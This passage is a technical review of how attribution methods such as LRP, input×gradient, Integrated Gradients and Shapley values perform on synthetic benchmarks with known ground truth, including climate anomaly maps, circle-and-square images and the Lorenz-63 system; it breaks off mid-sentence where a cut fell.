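The features are sea surface temperature anomalies, or deviations from the normal value for the time of year, in 458 cells of a global grid. Each cell covers 10 by 10 degrees. Mamalakis and colleagues generated one million artificial maps of these anomalies from a multivariate normal distribution with the same correlations between cells as in monthly observations, so neighbouring cells tend to be warm or cold together.

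Each local function consists of six straight pieces that meet at five break points, one of which is always at zero. The slopes are random but similar in neighbouring cells. A cell can respond differently to warm and cold water, just as the climate outside the tropics responds differently to El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific. The highest tenth of the outputs came from maps that resembled La Niña, and the lowest tenth from maps that resembled El Niño.

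Mamalakis and colleagues then trained a ReLU network with six hidden layers, narrowing from 512 neurons to 16, on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They wanted a near-perfect network because the true contributions are derived from $F$, while the attribution methods explain the network. If the network had learned a different function, even a perfect explanation of it would not match the true contributions.

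### How the methods scored

Mamalakis and colleagues tested eight methods, including Smooth Gradient, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They scored each method's map by its correlation with the true contributions. In their first example, the true output is 0.0660 and the network predicted 0.0802.

| Method | Correlation in the first example | Average over the test maps |
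|---|---|---|
| gradient | −0.08 | about 0 |
| Smooth Gradient | −0.10 | about 0 |
| input×gradient | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| occlusion | about 0.82 | about 0.8 |
| z-rule | about 0.82 | about 0.8 |
| positive-only rule | about 0.58, against absolute values | lower than the z-rule |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | about 0.58, against absolute values | no attributions for negative outputs |

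The gradients failed because they measure how sensitive the output is to each input, not how much each input contributed to it. Warm and cold anomalies are equally common in the data, so the sign of the slope alone barely helps predict the sign of the contribution. In the first example, the gradient was negative in the eastern tropical Pacific, which had raised the output, and positive in the tropical Atlantic, which had lowered it.

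The second example is the negative prediction for which Deep Taylor decomposition returned nothing. Its true output is $-0.1474$. Input×gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the z-rule again correlated with the true contributions at 0.8 to 0.85.

### Dropping negative features or mixing them in

In the small network worked through earlier, the positive-only rule gave positive relevance to a feature that had lowered the output, instead of just leaving it out. To test whether this also happens across the benchmark, Mamalakis and colleagues correlated the rule's maps with two altered versions of the known contributions. In one they set all negative contributions to zero, and in the other they replaced every contribution with its absolute value. When the network's prediction was negative, they reversed the sign of the correlation, because the rule had passed the negative sign on to every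 feature.

A small example shows how the comparison works. Suppose four features truly contribute $(3, 1, -3, -1)$, and four methods return different maps:

| Map | Correlation with the signed truth | With negatives set to zero | With absolute truth | Absolute map with absolute truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct: (3, 1, −3, −1) | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 1 |
| negatives dropped: (3, 1, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
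| signs mixed: (3, 1, 3, 1) | 0 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| every sign reversed: (−3, −1, 3, 1) | −1 | −0.91 | 0 | 1 |

A rule that dropped negative features would match the true contributions with the negative ones set to zero, while a rule that mixed them in with the positive features would match the absolute values of the true contributions. In the climate task, the positive-only rule correlated systematically more strongly with the absolute values, so it gave relevance to features that had lowered the output. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that this happened in all 100,000 test maps, but their evidence is a pair of histograms that shows a clear overall shift without comparing the two scores for each map.

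The diagnostic also shows that the score of 0.58 is not comparable with the z-rule's 0.82, because only the z-rule's score depends on getting the signs right. In the table above, the map with mixed signs scores 1 against the absolute truth and 0 against the signed truth. Part of the 0.58 may reflect the size of the anomalies. Every local function is zero when the anomaly is zero, so a large anomaly tends to make a large contribution of either sign. A large anomaly also tends to activate some of the 512 first-layer neurons strongly, and the positive-only rule assigns high relevance to inputs that do this.

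Scoring by absolute values can therefore hide a sign failure completely. In the last column of the table, the correct map, the mixed map and the fully reversed map all get a perfect score. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found the same problem when explaining a network that imitates a chaotic system with known equations. They note that adding up absolute attributions discards the sign, which is where the families of methods differ most.

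Even correlation with the signed truth can miss sign errors, because adding a constant to every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, the map $(6, 4, 0, 2)$ correlates perfectly with $(3, 1, -3, -1)$ but has no negative values. Counting the correct signs or measuring the average error in the original units would detect this.

### Four methods at 0.8

Four methods tied at about 0.8, but the four results are not independent. Ancona and colleagues proved, and Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge, that input×gradient and the z-rule are the same method in a ReLU network. Their agreement therefore confirms that the software works correctly but is not evidence that the z-rule is accurate.

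The other two methods, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, have an advantage here because they recover the true contributions of $F$ exactly. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion equals the input times the average derivative as one feature moves from zero to its actual value. Integrated Gradients takes the average as all features move together. In an additive function, the derivative for one feature does not depend on the others, so the two averages are equal and both methods return $C_i(x_i)$.

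Input×gradient has no such guarantee, because it uses only the slope at the actual input. Suppose a local function rises with slope 1 until $x_i = 1$ and then falls with slope $-1$. At $x_i = 1.5$ the true contribution is $+0.5$, but input×gradient gives $1.5 \times (-1) = -1.5$. The method is exact only if no break point lies between zero and the input. Its correlation still averaged about 0.8, so such errors did not noticeably reduce it. However, the benchmark does not show that the z-rule always gets the sign right.

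If Integrated Gradients and occlusion are exact for $F$, they must fall short of a perfect score because the network differs from $F$. The score of 0.8 therefore reflects the network's errors more than the methods' own. Mamalakis and colleagues also applied input×gradient to the linear regression, which shows how much the model matters. The method is exact for a linear model, yet its average correlation with the truth fell to about 0.55.

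When features are correlated, a network can explain over 99% of the variance and still divide its predictions among the features differently from the true function $F$. Suppose that two neighbouring cells nearly always have the same temperature and that $F(x) = 2x_1$. A network that computes $3x_1 - x_2$ will predict almost equally well. At $x = (1, 1)$ both give 2, but the contributions are $(2, 0)$ in $F$ and $(3, -1)$ in the network. A method that correctly reports the network's $-1$ would lose points when scored against $F$.

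More training data helps because it includes more cases where the two cells differ, and those cases distinguish the functions. With few samples, networks that start from different random weights can reach similar accuracy with different attributions. A scientist who wants to learn about the climate rather than about one network can train several networks and check whether a feature's attribution has the same sign in each. Adding up the attributions of neighbouring cells also helps, since $2 + 0 = 3 - 1$.

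The positive-only rule was applied to the same network as the other methods, and differences between that network and $F$ cannot explain why every value in the rule's maps has the sign of the output.

### When features interact

An additive function has no interactions, so it cannot show how the methods divide an effect that several features produce together. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, use an auction as an example. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher price. They write the maximum of two positive bids as a small ReLU network:

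$$f = \tfrac12 \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12 \max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12 \max(0, x_2 - x_1).$$

With a zero baseline, the methods that tied in the climate task no longer agree, and the positive-only rule gives the exact Shapley values:

| Method | Bidder offering 1,100 | Bidder offering 900 |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule, input×gradient and Integrated Gradients | 1,100 | 0 |
| occlusion | 200 | 0 |
| exact Shapley values | 650 | 450 |
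| positive-only rule | 650 | 450 |

The z-rule assigns no relevance to the second bidder, even though the item would have sold for 900 without the first bidder. The climate benchmark could not have revealed this weakness. The example also fits the observation by Letzgus and colleagues that larger values of γ, especially in the lower layers, bring LRP closer to Shapley values.

However, the positive-only rule's success depends on how the network computes the price. A network could compute the same price as $\max(0, x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. The rule then gives 200 to the first bidder and 900 to the second, so the losing bidder appears to matter most. The z-rule still returns 1,100 and 0, because input×gradient depends only on the function. The auction also doesn't test signs, since no bid can lower the price. The positive-only rule may come closer than the z-rule to a fair division when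 all effects are positive and features interact, but that doesn't help with the climate task, where many contributions are negative.

### The same prediction against four baselines

The true contributions in the climate benchmark assume a zero baseline. LRP and input×gradient have that baseline built in, so the benchmark suits them. A zero baseline is sensible for this benchmark because zero means a normal temperature, but it does not suit every dataset.

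Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that attribution in regression has no definite answer without a baseline. They trained a small network to estimate the global average temperature from a map of one year's air temperatures. The data came from 80 runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100, and the network had to ignore natural fluctuations that differ between runs. Its average error was about 0.068°C.

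They then explained one prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022, using Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP with four baselines:

| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Sum of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| all zeros | almost 0°C | +15.4°C |
| average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C |
| the year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| average of 2070–2100 | about 18°C | −2.6°C |

For 2022, the Himalayas had a clearly positive attribution relative to 1850–1880 and a clearly negative one relative to 2070–2100. With the zero baseline they hardly stood out, and the map mostly showed the warm regions between 55°S and 55°N. All of these attributions can be correct because each compares 2022 with a different baseline. The Himalayas made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century and cooler than the end of the twenty-first.

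The two methods gave almost identical maps for each baseline, probably because the network was small and the task nearly linear. Changing the baseline affected the result far more than changing the method. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing methods that use different baselines, since a reader could mistake the difference in baselines for a disagreement between methods.

LRP's built-in baseline can also make the sign depend on the unit of measurement. If a grid cell is at $-10$°C and the derivative of the output there is 0.001, input×gradient gives it an attribution of $-0.01$. In kelvin, the temperature is 263.15 and the derivative is the same, so the attribution becomes $+0.263$, even though a network whose biases compensate for the change of unit makes exactly the same predictions. A cell at exactly 0°C would get no attribution, even if its temperature was highly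 unusual for the place and season. Centring the data on their average before training, as in the climate benchmark, makes zero a useful baseline because it then represents the average.

### Reference values for LRP

Letzgus and colleagues argue that in classification the decision threshold provides a natural reference, with positive scores for the class and negative scores against it. A predicted price or energy has no such threshold, so the user has to choose a reference value $\tilde{y}$ and explain $f(x) - \tilde{y}$. In the auction, a seller who would not accept less than 1,000 would set $\tilde{y} = 1{,}000$ and attribute the extra 100 to the first bidder alone.

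Subtracting 1,000 from the output leaves the LRP map essentially unchanged, because it changes only the bias of the last layer, which LRP usually leaves unexplained. Letzgus and colleagues propose two solutions. The first trains a new network to predict $f(x) - \tilde{y}$ with the last bias frozen, so that the network has to change its other weights. The second rewrites the last layers of the existing network without changing the function it computes.

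The rewriting method removes the largest activations, which represent coarse effects, by capping every neuron in the last hidden layer at a common level. In the auction network, the three neurons have the values 2,000, 200 and 0. A cap of 100 reduces these to 100, 100 and 0, which add up to the required 100 when weighted by ½. Letzgus and colleagues then express each shifted neuron as a combination of three ordinary ReLUs, so that LRP can continue to the layers below. Applying the positive-only rule to the next layer down gives the bidders 77.5 and 22.5. This is closer to the correct 100 and 0 than the result of rescaling the original map, which would have been about 59 and 41.

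Letzgus and colleagues tested five small datasets with 4 to 13 features, using Shapley values as the correct attributions. They applied the γ-rule with $\gamma = 2.5$ in the first layer and $\gamma = 0$ in the second. Rewriting the network reduced the mean squared error by more than 22% compared with rescaling the map, and retraining reduced it by 17%. They kept only cases where the prediction was at or above the reference value, so no explanation had a negative total. The test supports the method as a way of changing the reference, but provides little evidence about signs when the prediction is below the reference value.

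Letzgus and colleagues did produce negative totals in a demonstration on photographs of faces. They used a network based on VGG-16 to estimate each person's age and explained its estimates relative to 10, 40 and 80 years. For a 96-year-old, the whole face had positive relevance relative to 10 years, but relative to 80 years the positive relevance was mainly around the eyes. For a baby, the maps became strongly negative as the reference age rose. The baby's hat became more important at the older reference ages. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the network had associated the hat with a higher age, perhaps because it looked like white hair.

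These maps come from composite LRP with the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, so they would miss any evidence for youth and old age that those layers had already combined. No one knows how much a hat or a pair of eyes truly contributes to the estimated age, so we cannot tell from the photographs whether this happened.

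## An image benchmark with known evidence for and against a class

In the climate task, each input always represented the same place on the globe. In a photograph, an object can appear anywhere and a pixel's meaning depends on the shape it belongs to, so image networks use convolutional layers. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff built a second benchmark for these networks, published in 2022 in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. Composite LRP ranked first on this benchmark, while the z-rule and input×gradient, which had tied for first in the regression task, ranked in the middle.

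### Circles against squares

Each image is 65 by 65 pixels and shows circular and square frames. Frame pixels have the value 1 and all others have the value 0. The frames vary randomly in number, size and position but never overlap. The network has to decide which kind of frame covers more area. Mamalakis and colleagues modelled the task on remote sensing, where software picks out patterns such as clouds or weather fronts.

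Relative to a blank image, the correct attribution for the class "more squares" is $+1$ for every pixel of a square frame, $-1$ for every pixel of a circular frame and 0 for the background. These values add up to the difference in area between the square and circular frames. For the class "more circles", the signs are reversed. Many of the images show both shapes, so they contain evidence for and against each class.

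Mamalakis and colleagues present this as another additive function, like the one in the climate task, but they note that a pixel's contribution depends on its neighbours. A single bright pixel is neither a circle nor a square. Removing a whole frame changes the difference in area by the number of pixels in the frame, but dividing that change equally among the pixels is a convention. A network might recognise squares mainly by their corners, and a faithful map of that network would then score lower because its values are uneven.

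The network has three convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and then three dense layers. It was trained on 450,000 images and correctly classified just over 99% of another 50,000. As in the climate task, Mamalakis and colleagues wanted a near-perfect network, but high accuracy doesn't show how the network weighs each pixel.

### The scores and what they mean

Mamalakis and colleagues discuss two test images in detail, each with two squares and one circle. In the first, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle 180. In the second, the circle covers 342 pixels and the squares 255. The network classified both correctly. Their composite LRP uses the z-rule in the dense layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers.

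| Method | Approximate correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| composite LRP | 0.8–0.9 |
| composite LRP with the flat rule | 0.7 |
| input×gradient and z-rule | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| positive-only rule and Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.1–0.2 |

They also calculated the correlations for many other images. They report that composite LRP systematically had the highest correlations, the positive-only rule had the lowest, and the rest were in between, but they do not show the distribution.

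A map that gives $+1$ to every frame pixel, whatever the frame's shape, would correlate with the truth at 0.19 in the first image and 0.14 in the second. The positive-only rule scores in the same range, so the missing sign is enough to explain its low score. The rule marked all the frames and not the background, but it marked the frames that opposed the class as support for it. A map that marks only the winning frames and leaves the others blank would score 0.79 and 0.77. So, as in the climate task, the rule mixed the negative features in with the positive ones instead of dropping them.

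Composite LRP's top score, a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9, doesn't prove that it gets the signs right. The second imaginary map shows that a map with no negative values can reach almost 0.8. The evidence for correct signs comes from composite LRP's maps themselves, in which the two shapes have opposite signs.

The middle scores come from noise more than from a consistent error of sign. Input×gradient gave mostly positive values to one shape and mostly negative values to the other, as it should, but with a lot of scatter. If each frame pixel gets its correct value of $\pm 1$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation is roughly

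$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.55 then corresponds to $\sigma \approx 1.5$. With normally distributed noise, about a quarter of the frame pixels would have the wrong sign. But the sum over a frame of 180 pixels would be about $180 \pm 20$, so its sign would be practically certain. A user could therefore add up the attributions within an object to find out whether the whole object raised or lowered the score. This doesn't work for the positive-only rule, because all its values have the same sign.

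The plain gradient also gave the two shapes mostly the right signs. Smooth Gradient gave mostly negative values in the first image and mostly positive values in the second. Mamalakis and colleagues don't explain this, but their formula adds noise to each copy of the image, with a standard deviation as large as the difference between a frame and the background, so the noisy copies may hardly have resembled the images the network had learned from.

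### Explaining the class that the network rejected

For the second image, Mamalakis and colleagues also explained why the network gave "more squares" a low probability. They recommend this as good practice, because evidence against a rejected class can be as informative as evidence for the chosen one. For the "more squares" class, the ground-truth attribution is positive for the squares and negative for the circle.

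LRP starts from the score before the network converts it into a probability, and this score was negative. The positive-only rule passed the negative sign on to all three frames, and PatternAttribution also made them all negative. Deep Taylor decomposition returned nothing, as it had for negative predictions in the climate task. Composite LRP was again closest to the truth, and the gradient-based methods again got most of the signs right, but with noise.

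The positive-only rule gave the squares the wrong sign in both explanations, positive for "more circles" and negative for "more squares". The circle had the right sign both times, because the larger shape determines the sign of each score and the rule copies that sign to every frame. Explaining the rejected class therefore doesn't expose the error. A reader who sees every frame count for one class and against the other might think the two maps confirm each other.

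### Gradient noise

Mamalakis and colleagues attribute part of the noise to gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients in deep networks to look random. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the effect in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* by calculating the gradients of untrained ReLU networks, which took a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but in a 24-layer network the gradients resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

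The explanation counts paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network on which every neuron is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input activates half the neurons in each layer, and that two inputs have a quarter of the neurons in common. Of the neurons that are active for the first input, half are then active for the second. A path through $L$ layers stays active with probability $1/2^L$, and since different paths have unrelated random weights, only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. The correlation between the gradients is therefore

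$$\frac{1}{2^L},$$

which is about 3% for five layers and 0.1% for ten. Skip connections slow the decline considerably.

This result applies only loosely to the frame images. It concerns networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. It also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas the noise in an attribution map is between neighbouring pixels of the same input. Depth alone can't explain why the z-rule did worse here than in the climate task, because the climate network, with six hidden layers, was about as deep as this one.

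The truth map may be part of the reason. It gives all the pixels of a frame the same value, but in a convolutional network each pixel acts through several overlapping filters with different weights, so neighbouring pixels need not contribute equally. The positive-only rule averages over many paths and smooths out these differences. Composite LRP inherits this smoothness from its convolutional layers, which would raise its score whether or not the pixels actually contribute equally.

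Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the blank image to the actual one, which should also reduce noise. It did no better than input×gradient, probably because the gradient barely changes along that line. In a ReLU network without biases, it wouldn't change at all.

The gradient noise also contradicts the general claim in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that LRP does not suffer from gradient shattering because it does not rely on gradients. This can't be true of the z-rule, because its maps are identical to those of input×gradient in a ReLU network. At most, the claim is true of the rules that smooth.

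### Pixels with the value zero

Input×gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so a pixel with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. The same is true of every LRP rule in this comparison except the flat rule, because the other rules divide relevance in proportion to $x_i w_{ij}$. This is an advantage on the frame images. In the first image, 3,775 of the 4,225 pixels are background, and these methods correctly assign 0 to all of them regardless of the network's weights.

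To see what happens when zero has a different meaning, Mamalakis and colleagues repeated an experiment by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), who had introduced it in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. The experiment adds a constant $m$ to every input and changes the biases of the first layer to compensate:

$$w^{T}(x + m) + (b - w^{T} m) = w^{T} x + b.$$

The first layer computes the same values as before, so the two networks have the same gradients and make the same predictions. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations of those predictions should be the same too.

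Kindermans and colleagues used a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, which recognised 98.3% of handwritten digits. When they subtracted 1 from every pixel, the maps changed for input×gradient, for LRP and for Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. The maps did not change for PatternAttribution or for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, set to the lowest pixel value in the data. But when they added a checkerboard pattern instead, it showed up in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline they tried. Only PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from how the data vary, was unaffected.

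In the frame images, subtracting 1 turns the frames into zeros and the background into $-1$. The maps from composite LRP with the flat rule, Deep SHAP, PatternAttribution and the two plain gradient methods stayed much the same. Input×gradient, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and all the other LRP rules, including ordinary composite LRP, gave very different maps. Most of them highlighted the outlines of the frames and left the frames blank. Pixels with value zero can't receive relevance, so the outlines must consist of background pixels next to the frames. A new network trained on the shifted images gave very similar maps, so the altered biases did not cause the changes.

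The flat rule passes the test because it ignores pixel values. It spreads relevance evenly in the lowest layer, and everything above that layer is the same in both networks. The resulting maps are less detailed. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) had used the choice of cut-off layer to control how coarse a map is, and the lower correlation of 0.7 fits this loss of detail.

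Mamalakis and colleagues call the problem ignorance to zero input. They illustrate it with the function $\sum_i \cos(x_i)$ at $x = 0$, where each feature contributes $\cos(0) = 1$ to the sum but gets an attribution of zero. Whether that is an error depends on the baseline. Relative to $x = 0$, zero is correct because no feature has changed the sum. Similarly, in the shifted images, an all-zero baseline represents a picture filled with the brightness of the frames instead of an empty one, so the methods measure something different from what the truth map shows. Mamalakis and colleagues accept this reading and suggest treating such maps as explanations relative to an all-zero image. The practical problem remains, because LRP users can't choose another baseline without changing the rule, the data or the network, and few will check what zero means in their data.

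### Which method has which fault

Mamalakis and colleagues summarise their findings as three desirable properties:

| Method | Can separate positive from negative | Resists gradient noise | Handles zero-valued inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | yes | no | yes |
| Smooth Gradient | yes | no | yes |
| input×gradient | yes | no | no |
| z-rule | yes | no | no |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | no | yes |
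| Deep SHAP | yes | no | yes |
| positive-only rule | no | yes | no |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | no | yes | no |
| PatternAttribution | no | yes | yes |
| composite LRP | yes | yes | no |
| composite LRP with the flat rule | yes | yes | yes |

Some entries are generous. Smooth Gradient gets a "yes" for the sign although one sign dominated its map for each of the two worked images. The column therefore records whether a method can return both signs, not whether the signs are correct. Smooth Gradient also measures sensitivity, so the truth map does not strictly apply to it. Integrated Gradients gets a "yes" for zero-valued inputs because users can choose its baseline, although it failed the shift test with the baseline that Mamalakis and colleagues used.

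The table also explains much of the difference from the climate task. The z-rule's two weaknesses did little harm there, because zero meant a normal temperature and was the natural baseline, and the gradients were not too noisy. In the frame images, noise limits the z-rule's correlation to 0.5–0.6, and after the shift the zeros are a problem too. Only composite LRP with the flat rule has all three properties, but it came second on the original images. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting, and advise users to compare several.

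### Atmospheric rivers

The second part of the study has no ground truth for the attributions. It uses ClimateNet, a public collection of simulated weather maps on which experts have marked atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of water vapour. The maps cover 456 days between 1996 and 2013. Mamalakis and colleagues cut each map into six segments and trained a network to classify a segment as having none, one, or two or more atmospheric rivers. The network had eight convolutional layers and two dense ones, and its inputs were the east–west wind, the north–south wind and the total water vapour. They trained it on 2,370 segments, and it classified 62% of another 366 correctly.

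They explained one segment, which contained two atmospheric rivers and which the network had classified correctly. In the map for the east–west wind, the methods behaved as follows:

| Method | Map for "two or more atmospheric rivers" |
|---|---|
| gradient, Smooth Gradient, input×gradient, Integrated Gradients, z-rule | too noisy to interpret |
| positive-only rule, Deep Taylor decomposition | only positive values, largest at the winds around the two rivers |
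| composite LRP, Deep SHAP | the same areas, more clearly |
| composite LRP with the flat rule | two broad patterns close to the marked rivers |
| PatternAttribution | mainly one of the two rivers |
| PatternNet, which estimates the signal that the network responds to | every area where the wind was positive |

The z-rule's failure is the most useful result here, because it shows that a rule can keep the sign of attributions and still produce a map nobody can read. This network was nearly twice as deep as the one for the frame images. The clear maps are weaker evidence, because a map that agrees with a meteorologist isn't necessarily faithful to the network. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that the experts' marks are not the truth, since the network could be using information from elsewhere in the segment. The example also doesn't fully match the table of faults, which lists Deep SHAP as prone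 to gradient noise, although its map was among the clearest for this network.

Mamalakis and colleagues then asked why the network had given a low probability to "no atmospheric rivers". The readable maps showed roughly the same patterns with the opposite sign, which they took as confirmation that the network had based its decision on the two rivers. The positive-only rule's map is very little evidence of this, because the rule tends to produce one pattern for every class and a negative score reverses its sign. Its second map would probably have looked the same whatever the network had used. Deep SHAP propagates signed differences and doesn't have this problem, so its map is stronger evidence. But all of this evidence comes from one segment and a network that is wrong more than a third of the time.

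### Why composite LRP does so well on the frames

Composite LRP succeeds here even though Sixt and colleagues found that its relevance still converges to a fixed pattern within the convolutional layers. The following explanation is an inference from the design of the images, and nobody appears to have tested it on this benchmark.

If each max-pooling layer halves the resolution, as is usual, the dense layers receive a grid of about 8 by 8 cells, each covering a patch about 8 pixels wide. The z-rule can give each cell its own sign and strength. The convolutional layers then fill in the detail without changing any signs. Ignoring the overlap between patches, the relevance of pixel $i$ in cell $c$ is approximately

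$$R_i \approx s_c\, p_i, \qquad p_i \ge 0,$$

where $s_c$ is the signed strength of the cell and $p_i$ is the fixed picture that the convolutional layers produce. The truth map has almost the same form. The picture is the set of frame pixels, and the sign depends only on which frame a pixel belongs to. Since frames never overlap, most cells contain parts of only one frame, and one sign per cell is enough.

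The approximation fails where a cell contains evidence both for and against the class, because all its pixels then get the same sign. In the earlier small networks, composite LRP gave $x_2$ the wrong sign for a similar reason once the subtraction moved below the top layer. Comparing the areas of separate objects also requires a subtraction, which a network can do entirely in its dense layers.

The fixed picture causes no harm in these images either, because every bright pixel belongs to a frame and every frame matters. In brain scans, not everything that stands out matters. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) compares attribution maps with verified regions in scans, using tasks such as predicting the volume of the hippocampus, a brain structure. In that task, composite LRP with the ε-rule and the positive-only rule had a false-positive rate of 0.72, and adding the flat rule lowered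 it to 0.44. Smooth Gradient had a rate of 0.00. These rates measure location, not sign, so they don't test the inference directly, but they are what one would expect if the convolutional layers highlight whatever stands out in the scan, whether or not the output depends on it.

### What a harder benchmark would need

The most direct test would place opposing evidence within the same cell, for example a tiny circle inside a tiny square, or two fine textures that are evidence for different classes and alternate every few pixels. The network would then have to combine the evidence at least partly in its convolutional layers. If the inference is right, composite LRP should lose its advantage there, while the z-rule should still get the signs right on average, unless its attributions are too noisy for the average to be meaningful.

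A harder benchmark should also include bright pixels that don't matter. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that many tasks with known ground truth avoid realistic correlations between the relevant features and the rest of the image. In photographs, for instance, the background reveals the lighting, so a network may subtract the background's brightness from the object's. The background then makes a real negative contribution, even though it carries no information about the class on its own. The frame images have an empty background, which excludes such cases and also hides the zero-input fault.

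A benchmark should also vary the sizes of the contributions. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, object that the frame benchmark checks only whether a feature's effect is positive or negative. This is slightly unfair, because the correlation also penalises uneven values within a frame, but no frame should ever get more relevance per pixel than another. They propose an alternative in which each kind of shape has its own weight, such as 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, so a good map has to get the proportions right.

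None of these changes would show where a trained network subtracts. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that ground truth derived from synthetic data may not match the imperfect model that training produces, and uses networks with hand-set weights instead. Two such networks would be enough to test composite LRP. Both would compute the same function of the same images, but one would subtract in its dense layers and the other in its convolutional layers. The true contributions would be identical, so any difference in sign between the two relevance maps would come from the rule.

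## Whether other simulated data give the same ranking

The two benchmarks with signed true contributions both come from Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff. The z-rule tied for first in one, composite LRP came first in the other, and the positive-only rule did badly in both. This ranking could depend on that group's choice of functions, images and scores. Four studies by other groups also used simulated data, but only two scored the sign of the attributions, and none was designed to test composite LRP.

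### A chaotic system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues' chaotic system is Lorenz-63, a strongly simplified model of convection in a fluid. Three numbers describe its state:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The state circles within one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny change in $x$ or $y$ can determine which lobe it enters next.

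Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They standardised the inputs, so an input of zero represents the average state.

Because the equations are known, they could calculate the true slope $J_{oi}$ of each future variable $o$ with respect to each current variable $i$ without using the network. They then built one reference for each family of methods. With $u$ for the standardised state and the average state as the baseline, the references are:

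| Family | Reference |
|---|---|
| gradient | $J_{oi}(u)$ |
| input×gradient and LRP | $u_i\, J_{oi}(u)$ |
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley values | $u_i \int_0^1 J_{oi}(t u)\, dt$ |

Each reference is an existing method's formula with the true slopes in place of the network's. If input×gradient scores well against its own reference, the network has learned the right slopes, but the slope times the input may still not be the contribution a user wants to know.

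Higgs and colleagues tested the ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in every layer, along with two variants that replace it in the penultimate layer, one with the positive-only rule and one with the γ-rule. They call the positive-only variant LRP-α1β0. It is milder than the positive-only rule in the climate benchmark because it has signed rules above and below its one positive-only layer, so it can still return both signs.

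They compared the methods at 500 states. With three inputs and three outputs, this gives 4,500 attributions per method.

| Methods compared | Correlation of signed values | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| input×gradient with the ε-rule or the γ-rule variant | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| input×gradient with the positive-only variant | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| gradient family with the input×gradient and LRP family | −0.08 to 0.02 | up to 0.35 |

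Using the positive-only rule in just one layer lowered the agreement with input×gradient from 0.95 to 0.68. The absolute values agreed even less, so the rule changed the sizes of the attributions too. Higgs and colleagues also saw in their maps that the positive-only variant shifted importance from the upper parts of the lobes to the lower parts.

Their conclusion that the families differ most sharply in sign is based on the last row of the table. As in the climate task, the sign of a slope is a poor predictor of the sign of the attribution. But a steeper slope makes both numbers larger in magnitude, so someone who compares only absolute values could conclude that the two methods partly agree.

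Signs are less useful than absolute values for telling the two attribution families apart. These methods had the right sign in 90% to 100% of cases against their own references and in 65% to 76% against each other's. Higgs and colleagues left out the smallest quarter of the reference values, whose signs are mostly numerical noise. The correlation of absolute values fell much further, from 0.86–0.99 (excluding the positive-only variant) to 0.19–0.33.

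This differs from the climate task, where input×gradient and Integrated Gradients tied. The Lorenz equations multiply variables together, so the slope at the current state can differ greatly from the average slope along the path from the average state. The baseline can't be the cause, because both families measure from the average state here. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the change from the average forecast. For a user who wants that property, the third reference is the relevant one, and the z-rule gets roughly a quarter to a third of the signs wrong against it.

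The study also gives more reason to suspect that the climate network may have divided its predictions among the inputs differently from the true function. Higgs and colleagues found that most explanations matched their references best near the crossing between the lobes, where the forecasts were less accurate. Within the lobes, small errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well with the wrong slopes. A good explanation method can therefore look poor even when the network explains 99.99% of the variance.

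Higgs and colleagues advise against the positive-only rule when an output can be positive or negative. They consider the rule a natural choice for a network that estimates radar reflectivity, because that output is never negative and the network's developers cared mainly about extreme values.

### Simulated tables of data

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used data that look like a spreadsheet, with one row per case and one column per feature. As in the climate benchmark, the outcome is a sum of separate effects:

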